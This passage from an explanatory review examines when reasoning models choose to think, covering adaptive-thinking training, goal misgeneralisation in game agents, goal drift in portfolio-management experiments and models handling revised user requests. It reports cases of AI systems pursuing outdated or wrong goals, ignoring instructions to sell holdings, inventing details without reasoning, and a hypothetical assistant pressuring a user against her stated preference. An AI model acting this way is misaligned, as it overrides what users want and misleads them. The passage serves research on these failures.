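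### Less thinking on the hardest puzzles

The best-known evidence for the opposite error comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles with adjustable difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where they stopped solving any, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

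Critics soon replied that some of the puzzles were unfair. Several of the harder river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so stopping early was the right response. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and a puzzle with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. Writing them all out tests whether a model can sustain a long output more than whether it can reason, and a model may stop because the full list would not fit.

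Even where the criticism does not apply, the drop is an error only if the models would have solved more puzzles when made to continue. The result is also weak evidence about current systems, because the models date from early 2025 or before and far stronger ones have replaced them.

### Training a model to choose whether to think

Some newer models start each response with a token that explicitly selects a mode, such as thinking first or answering immediately. Choosing this token is a metacontrol policy in its simplest form, and researchers can override the choice to see how the model would have done in the other mode.

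Training usually has two stages. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) first had their models copy about 600,000 maths answers with reasoning and another 600,000 without. This taught the models both modes but not when to use each. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries both modes on each problem.

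This second stage often fails because the model comes to use one mode for everything. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about documents and charts, and found that under standard GRPO the model soon stopped thinking altogether, however complex the question.

One cause of too little thinking on hard problems is a training bonus for short answers. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem eight times, four with thinking and four without, and is right every time. Each correct answer earns 1 point, and the short ones, written without thinking, earn an extra 0.01. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 1.005, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.005, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones get −1. Training then makes the model less likely to think, even though its reasoning was correct. Because of the division, a bonus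 a hundred times larger would have the same effect. After enough easy problems, the model stops thinking on hard ones too.

Wang and colleagues blame a different feature of GRPO, which spreads the credit for an answer over all its tokens. The token that selects the mode gets a hundredth of the credit in a 100-token answer, but only a ten-thousandth in a 10,000-token answer. Because answers with thinking are longer, a correct one strengthens the choice of mode far less than a correct answer without thinking does.

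To remedy this, they reward the mode token separately, using its entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Labiosa and Hanna used for fixed sets of actions. Early in training, the reward favours high entropy so that the model tries both modes on each question. Later, it favours low entropy, with more weight on the mode that has been right more often. The table shows the results of changing this schedule.

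| Training of the choice | Accuracy on charts | Share of chart questions with thinking | Accuracy on harder documents | Share of harder questions with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying examples only | 87.6% | 9.2% | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| High entropy throughout | 88.1% | 75.6% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| Low entropy throughout | 87.8% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| High entropy, then low | 89.1% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 61.9% |

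The model that never thought trailed the best version by 1.3 points on chart questions and by 7.8 points on the harder documents. A developer who tested it only on charts might have concluded that the training had worked.

Thinking only some of the time did not lower the last version's score on the harder documents. It scored 26.5% when it chose whether to think, compared with 26.1% when Wang and colleagues made it think every time and 21.7% when they prevented it from thinking.

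### Problems that teach the choice

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) show that the training problems matter as much as the reward. They first trained a model to choose between short and long reasoning on Countdown, the arithmetic game that Setlur and colleagues also used. In every configuration, the model settled on a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps. It always chose long reasoning when short answers earned no extra reward, and always chose short reasoning when the extra reward was too large.

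The model could not learn from the game how long to think, because correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels and using more tokens did not turn failures into successes. The larger model that Setlur and colleagues trained did gain from extra tokens on Countdown, so whether they help depends on the model as well as the game. Answers marked "short" were also about as long as those marked "long", so the label no longer indicated length.

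The team then switched to competition maths, which has a wide range of difficulty, and offered three modes. A correct answer of L tokens earned

b × γᴸ

with a starting value b of 1.3 for answering almost at once, 1.2 for brief reasoning and 1.0 for long reasoning. The first two shrank with every token and the last did not. The quickest mode therefore paid best up to about 800 tokens, brief reasoning up to about 3,000, and long reasoning beyond that. Answers in the two brief modes also counted as wrong if they ran past a fixed cap, so the model could not label an answer "brief" and then reason at length. A further adjustment discouraged it from overusing any one mode.

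The model continued to use all three modes. On new problems from the same source, it used the quickest mode mostly on the easiest level and long reasoning mostly on the hardest, although it had never seen the difficulty labels. Its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 79.6% for the original model, and its average answer length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811.

Kassenaar and colleagues also tested the trained model on an easier and a harder set of problems without further training. It used 76% fewer tokens than the original model on grade-school word problems, but only 12% fewer on AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning. It had therefore learned to respond to difficulty in problems it had not been trained on. But these were all maths problems, and a harder problem of a familiar kind is a less demanding test than a new kind of problem.

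### From maths to other subjects

Most of these models learn when to think from maths problems alone, because programs can check the answers. Tests on other subjects then show whether what they learned carries over.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, ran the broadest comparison. They treat reasoning as an investment with an expected return of

s × r − (1 − s) × φ(c) − αc

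where s is the model's chance of solving the problem, r is the reward for a correct answer, c is the number of tokens spent, φ(c) is a penalty for failed attempts that grows with their length, and α is the price of a token. This resembles the value of computation, with one important consequence for hard problems. Two problems may look equally hard, but if the model has no chance of solving one of them, it should think at length only about the other.

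A method called BET trains the model to state its chance of success and how much of its budget it will need, then either reason or declare the problem unsolvable. During training it attempts each problem 16 times. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses up to 0.2, depending on its length. Declaring the problem unsolvable earns 0.05 or 0.1 if all 16 attempts fail, but loses 0.8 if any of them succeeds.

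These numbers make the model slow to give up. Suppose it has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and the other 15 attempts all try. The chance that all 15 fail is 46%, so with the smaller bonus, giving up is worth 0.46 × 0.05 − 0.54 × 0.8, or about −0.41. Trying is worth at least 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.14. (Smaller terms in the reward adjust for length and for the model's forecasts.)

Zhou and colleagues trained three models this way on 20,000 maths problems, then tested them, along with several rival methods, on science questions, reasoning about stories, and logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with BET set to the smaller bonus for giving up.

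| Method | How it controls thinking | Maths accuracy | Accuracy in other subjects | Tokens per question in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No added control | 61.2% | 38.8% | 5,500 |
| BET | States a budget, may decline | 65.2% | 40.6% | 3,800 |
| CODA | Training rewards depend on difficulty | 63.8% | 40.3% | 4,700 |
| DEER | Stops when its answer looks settled | 60.1% | 34.9% | 4,500 |
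| VeriThinker | Trained to recheck less | 63.6% | 33.5% | 5,000 |
| DiffAdapt | Picks a mode before starting | 60.9% | 32.3% | 4,900 |
| KWTQ | Quits when predicted success is low | 52.4% | 13.9% | 1,800 |

VeriThinker and DiffAdapt look harmless or even helpful in maths but lose 5 to 7 points outside it, a drop that testing only on the training subject would have missed. The pattern depends partly on the model. On a different model, Qwen3-4B, DEER lost nothing outside maths, while DiffAdapt fell from 62.4% to 50.2%.

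KWTQ comes closest to planning too little in the sense used here. It leaves the reasoning model unchanged but adds a separate estimator that decides when to quit. With the estimator, accuracy on the law-school puzzles fell from 30.4% to 4.3%, and average length fell from 6,900 tokens to 1,700. The same model could solve more of the puzzles without the estimator, so more thinking would have helped. Each additional correct answer would have taken about 20,000 tokens, far fewer than the 86,000 that the base Qwen model in Zavidnyi and colleagues' study used for each extra AIME answer.

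Unfamiliarity is only part of the reason. KWTQ also cut accuracy on AIME from 30.0% to 14.7%, but hardly changed it on easier maths. The estimator seems to quit too readily when success is unlikely, and the problem is worse in subjects other than maths. Zhou and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, including KWTQ, whose developers might have chosen a better threshold for quitting.

The other failures are harder to classify. On the story questions, DiffAdapt raised DeepSeek-7B's average output length from 5,200 tokens to 5,700, but accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.2%. Thinking too little on average therefore cannot explain the loss.

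### Mixed results for the choice of mode

Two other studies used maths problems to train models to choose between thinking first and answering immediately, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their results differ.

The adaptive model trained by Xu and colleagues scored 50.4% on these questions, compared with 47.5% for a version that always thought and 35.3% for one that never did. It used 51% fewer tokens than the version that always thought. The larger of the two main models thought on 69% of the science questions, about 22% of the problems in an easier maths collection and about 90% of those in AIME, so it did not default to quick answers when the subject changed. The adaptive model's higher accuracy is less informative, because it had also been through a round of reinforcement learning that the other two versions had not.

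Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, tried a much cheaper method that adjusts only the token selecting the mode. Their version of Qwen3-8B lost accuracy almost everywhere:

| Test | Always thinking | Never thinking | Model chooses | Share with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maths (MATH500) | 96.6% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 20.8% | 42.5% | 53% |
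| Science (GPQA) | 58.8% | – | 55.4% | 67% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 49.5% | – | 35.4% | 55% |

The model thought more often on the harder and less familiar tests than on the easier maths, but within AIME it chose which problems to think about no better than chance. If it had picked 53% of the AIME problems at random and kept its original accuracy in each mode, it would have scored 20.8 + 0.53 × 44 = 44%. The same calculation gives 87% for the easier maths, where it actually scored 90.5%. The model had learned to tell easy problems from hard ones, but not which hard problems thinking would help it solve.

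Copying the maths examples may have damaged the model's reasoning or answers in other subjects, so too little thinking may not explain the whole loss. After the first stage, when the model had only copied examples, it scored 31.1% on science and 30.2% on programming, and it thought on about half of the science questions and 63% of the programming problems. The second stage raised both scores, even though the model thought less often on the programming problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, kept thinking on 98% of the science questions and lost only about a point there.

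These studies show no general tendency for models to think too little on unfamiliar subjects. Models trained on maths usually keep thinking when the subject changes, and the better methods save tokens without losing accuracy. The failures depend on the method, and several would have been hard to spot from maths results. All the models are small (1 to 32 billion parameters), and the gains are modest. BET raised Qwen3-4B's score on the science questions by 3 points, while scores varied by about 2 points between runs.

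### Agents with a stated budget

An agent that works through many steps faces a harder version of the same choice, because whatever it uses now is unavailable later. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language models to complete everyday requests by writing programs that operate simulated apps. At every turn, the model saw its total budget and how much was left. The budget limited steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and its size varied from task to task.

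Telling the models their step budget did not reliably make them finish within it. With 36 steps allowed, the untrained models with 9 billion and 4 billion parameters finished only 37% and 19% of tasks within budget, respectively. Training that penalised exceeding the budget raised both figures, and the models learned to use more steps on hard tasks and when the budget was larger. The better-trained versions made about 1.9 app calls per step with a 10-step budget and about 1.5 to 1.6 with a 32-step budget, while a version trained only to complete tasks made about one per step whatever its budget.

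These gains carried over to budgets not used in training, to harder tasks involving new apps, and to a separate test of personal assistants. On the harder tasks, the larger model kept improving when its budget rose above 29 steps, the most it had been allowed in training. By contrast, the models trained under a fixed token limit stayed near that limit when allowed more. Varying the budget during training and stating it each time probably caused this difference, though a limit on steps in an app differs from a limit on tokens of thought.

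The choice of penalty also mattered. Lamb and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best one at each budget. Rewarding only tasks finished within budget left an average gap of 3.3 percentage points. Adding a 1-point penalty for any overspending, even on a completed task, widened the gap to 6.0, perhaps because the models became too cautious near the limit. Cutting attempts off at the limit during training widened it further, to 7.6.

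Unlike the commuter with a closed bridge, the agents were told at every turn how much they could spend. The tests show that a learned policy can use this information on new tasks, but not whether an agent would notice for itself that an unfamiliar task needed more thought. The personal-assistant test also used the same programming interface as the training tasks, so the change was smaller than it may seem.

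### Turns without reasoning in Claude Code

In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained about how it chose when to think. The agent uses *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides at each turn how much to reason. Boris Cherny of Anthropic (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) read five transcripts in which a user had received poor results. In some turns the model had invented details, such as a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages. Cherny reported that those turns contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct.

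The user had requested high effort throughout, so a low effort setting did not cause the problem. Cherny said the data suggested that adaptive thinking gave some turns too little reasoning, and that the company was still investigating. Meanwhile, users could turn off adaptive thinking, which gave the model a fixed reasoning budget.

This is in effect the test of making a learner plan, but users ran it informally and got conflicting results. One reported a huge improvement. Another still got poor answers, including one session in which the model corrected itself repeatedly before finding the solution, which looks more like too much thinking than too little.

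A user sent in the five transcripts because they had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often a turn without reasoning goes well. Many turns in a programming session are simple enough that skipping reasoning is sensible. Reasoning alone also cannot produce a version number that the model does not know, although it might have led the model to look the number up. The clearest test would be to rerun the same turns many times with and without reasoning and count the invented details. Reports of Anthropic's later postmortem list three product changes, so the complaints may have had several causes. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the failed turns were especially unfamiliar.

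The case does show the limits of user controls. Lamb and colleagues note that users can influence how many tokens, tool calls or actions current frontier agents use. Moonshot AI built several effort levels into its Kimi K3 model by training a separate expert for each level and then combining the experts. In Claude Code, with a high effort setting, the model still determined how much to reason on each turn, and on some turns it did no reasoning.

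## Telling a failure to plan from a wrong goal or a lost ability

Claude Code users who turned off adaptive thinking got conflicting results, as one would expect if the model's bad answers had several causes. Any capable system that keeps pursuing an old target may also be doing so for one of several reasons. It may be planning too little, meaning that it has the new goal but doesn't plan for it. Or it may have learned a different goal in training, failed to detect that the target changed, or lost the ability to plan well.

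### The coin at the end of the level

The first experiments on learning a wrong goal used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so it had kept its skills. *Goal misgeneralization* means competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.

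Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. To find out what the original agent was pursuing, the researchers let it pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there, so it was not aiming for the wall. But its value estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no detectable effect on them. A planner that relied on those estimates would probably have stopped at the wall and still missed the coin.

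*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added the condition that the system must be able to pursue the intended goal in the new situation. The paper provisionally counts a system as able if a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough to make it pursue that goal. In the main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained with a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept getting penalties, although it could observe its rewards. When they flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability.

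The agent may have learned to follow its partner as a goal in itself. But following also resembles a cached habit that the agent uses instead of exploring, which is more demanding and was rarely necessary in training. Starting the agent with no partner to copy would help distinguish these explanations.

Later work suggests that 2% is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In two of the games, agents learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

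They also tried choosing levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that runs to the corner instead of to the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on those levels more often. In this game, the method prevented the error when only 1% of the original levels distinguished reaching the corner from reaching the cheese. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible score. With a poor estimate, one version did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys and opening chests.

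In principle, regret would also pick out levels where a habit fails and planning would help. The agents in these mazes had no option to plan, so the experiments don't test this.

### Four tests

To act well after a change, a system needs the right goal, up-to-date information, a working planner and a decision to use it. An experimenter can supply some of these and see whether behaviour recovers. Announcing the change supplies information, while forcing the system to plan removes the decision. Reducing the time or computation that planning requires leaves the decision with the system but gives it more reason to plan. Asking the system for its current goal may reveal what it is pursuing.

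| Fault | Make it plan | Make planning cheaper | Announce the change | Ask for its current goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the new goal but does not plan | Acts correctly | Plans more and acts correctly, if it responds to the cost | No improvement, unless the news prompts planning | New goal |
| Learned a different goal | Pursues the wrong goal more effectively | May pursue the wrong goal more effectively | No improvement | Wrong goal, if its answer is accurate |
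| Has not registered the change | Plans for the old situation | Plans for the old situation | Acts correctly, if it then plans | Old goal, if the goal is what changed |
| Can no longer plan well | Plans badly | Plans more, but badly | No improvement | New goal |

Suppose the commuter's firm moves across town, and the next morning she drives to the old office. She has stopped at the café next door to it every day for years. If someone asks where she is going and she names the old address, she has not registered the move, and telling her should help. If she names the new address, the next step is to make her work out a route at the junction near home. If she then takes the right road, she was able to plan but had not done so. If she chooses a road that has since become one-way, her mental map is out of date. And if she works out an efficient route to the café, it may have been her real destination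 all along, which nobody could have known while the office was next door.

Asking where she is going may make her think, so one test can affect the next. An experimenter testing software can avoid this by restarting it from the same saved point each time. Whatever makes her plan should not also give her new information. A live traffic map, for example, would make her think about the route but would also show her that a bridge is closed.

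If a system's behavior doesn't change when planning requires fewer resources, that rules out little, because some systems, like Labiosa and Hanna's agent, cannot detect the reduction. If the system plans more and performs better, the extra planning may still not have been worth the resources it required before.

A stated goal is also imperfect evidence, because a system can know what someone wants without pursuing it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user. It knows she now prefers video calls, but it keeps booking restaurants and tries to persuade her to go.

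### Two faults at once

If the commuter hasn't heard about the move and also drives on autopilot, telling her may not be enough, and making her plan will only produce a good route to the old office. She needs both remedies. An experimenter who tried each separately might wrongly conclude that neither fault was present. Comparing four conditions is safer: no help, the news alone, forced planning alone, and both together.

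Some errors also belong to two categories. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and then judge which are feasible. This requires an agent to understand whether and how it could reach a target, so a mistake about its own abilities can lead it to choose the wrong one.

Forcing an agent to plan can lower its score when its goal is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot still aims for an old depot, where each delivery now loses 10 points, and its other trips score nothing. Acting from its cache, it gets there half the time and loses an average of 5 points per trip. If planning gets it there 90% of the time, it loses an average of 9. Counting arrivals at the old depot would show that the planner works but has the wrong destination. Someone who looked only at the score would think the planner was broken.

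Similarly, in the coloured-spheres task, the agent that skilfully followed the misleading partner scored far worse than one that moved at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues more generally that when an agent plans with learned models of the environment and of reward, a more accurate environment model can make it better at pursuing the wrong goal if the reward model is biased.

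### Changing an agent's goal midway

Several experiments have changed a language model's goal partway through a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated share portfolio. In one version, the model had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It had to detect that point itself. The longer the profit phase, the worse the models did afterwards. They erred more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones, even though their instructions were to sell high emitters.

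The researchers also asked the models for their goal at the end of a harder version, in which investors and others sent messages pressing for profit. GPT-4o mini usually gave a goal close to the old one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These answers matched how far each model had strayed, so GPT-4o mini's errors came at least partly from its goal. One possible cause is that models copy their own earlier actions, which would make the record of those actions work rather like a cache. Replacing the first phase with meaningless text of the same length mostly reduced the errors, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain them. The direct evidence for copying is only suggestive.

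Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reversed the goal in newer models. After 15 rounds in which the models were to maximise profit, the researchers rewrote the models' standing instructions to call for low emissions and ran 10 more rounds, with no message announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not, but Sonnet usually switched when it ran with extended thinking.

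Forced planning may explain this result, but the extra thinking may instead have helped mainly by making the model take account of the new instructions. All the models had instructions to reason aloud, and the standard Sonnet did so. In one transcript, it ranked the available shares by growth and split its money between the top two, which was a sensible plan for the old goal. The thinking version recognized that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate. The experimenters also decided which version would think, so the result does not show whether a model would have chosen to think.

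Menon and colleagues found a different failure when they had models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after a change of goal. Most recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old shares. In a related run, Qwen3-235B identified two old holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, even though its instructions already covered selling old investments. None of the four faults describes this well, because the model knew the goal and worked out what to do but did not do it. More planning would not necessarily help such a model.

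### When users revise their requests

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested eight models on 125 tasks in which a simulated user revised or withdrew requests before asking for an answer. The models fully solved 58–64% of the tasks when they received the final request in one message, but only 18–26% after the heaviest revisions. Conversation length explains little of this drop. In a comparison of average scores, the models scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in longer conversations without revisions, and 0.469 in equally long conversations with revisions.

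The researchers then gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, an exact statement of the final request just before it answered, with the old conversation still in view. Its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, which is 44% of the way to the 0.778 it scored from a single message. Losing track of the request therefore accounts for a substantial part of the problem. The rest is not a general lack of ability, because the model could do the tasks. Conclusions drawn from withdrawn requests may have stayed in the conversation and misled it. The experiment did not vary how much the model thought, so whether more planning would have helped is unknown.

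More recent models still have trouble with changing requests. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 181 website tasks. For example, a user might ask for a flight and then, once the results appeared, accept only nonstop ones. The models fully completed 28–43% of the tasks. They responded appropriately right after 67–69% of the revisions, but this did not guarantee success. GPT-6.1 Sol met 59% of the revised requirements when it had adjusted immediately and 47% when it had not. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 72% and 70%.

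Failing to notice the revision therefore explains only part of the difficulty. For one model, combining all the requests into a single up-to-date statement raised the average score from 0.647 to 0.718 and cut steps from 50 to 45. Clearing the history without rewriting the requests left the score unchanged. Many of the tasks were also hard in themselves. On 30 tasks where the user only added requirements, models did better in 32% of cases and worse in 28% when requirements arrived midway rather than all at the start.

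A model can mistake an altered problem for a familiar one even when it is told about the difference and reasons at length. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), models received altered versions of well-known puzzles. One puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but after much reasoning the model dismissed this as a typo and gave the usual solution.

### Which faults remain possible

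Some earlier results are easier to classify. The overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for unwanted food could probably still plan, whereas Palod and colleagues' maze model was probably unable to search empty grids. The people who did not adapt to Musial and colleagues' rearranged apartment may not have fully registered the change. Zavidnyi and colleagues made a model continue reasoning, but a lost ability is still possible in that case.

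None of the experiments on changed goals isolates the metacontrol policy, and neither do two further designs. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) has an agent make a plan and only then discover that missing tools or user preferences rule it out. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) inserts updates into a model's unfinished reasoning, with or without a sentence confirming that they came from the user. Both can test whether a model uses new information, but the information arrives after the model has begun to plan or reason.

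Labiosa and Hanna's agent would suit the missing experiment because its planner uses an accurate model of the environment and could be given the new goal directly. Researchers could train the agent until it mostly acts without planning, move the goal, and confirm that the planner finds good routes to it. They could then compare how the agent performs when it is forced to plan with how it performs when it can choose whether to plan.
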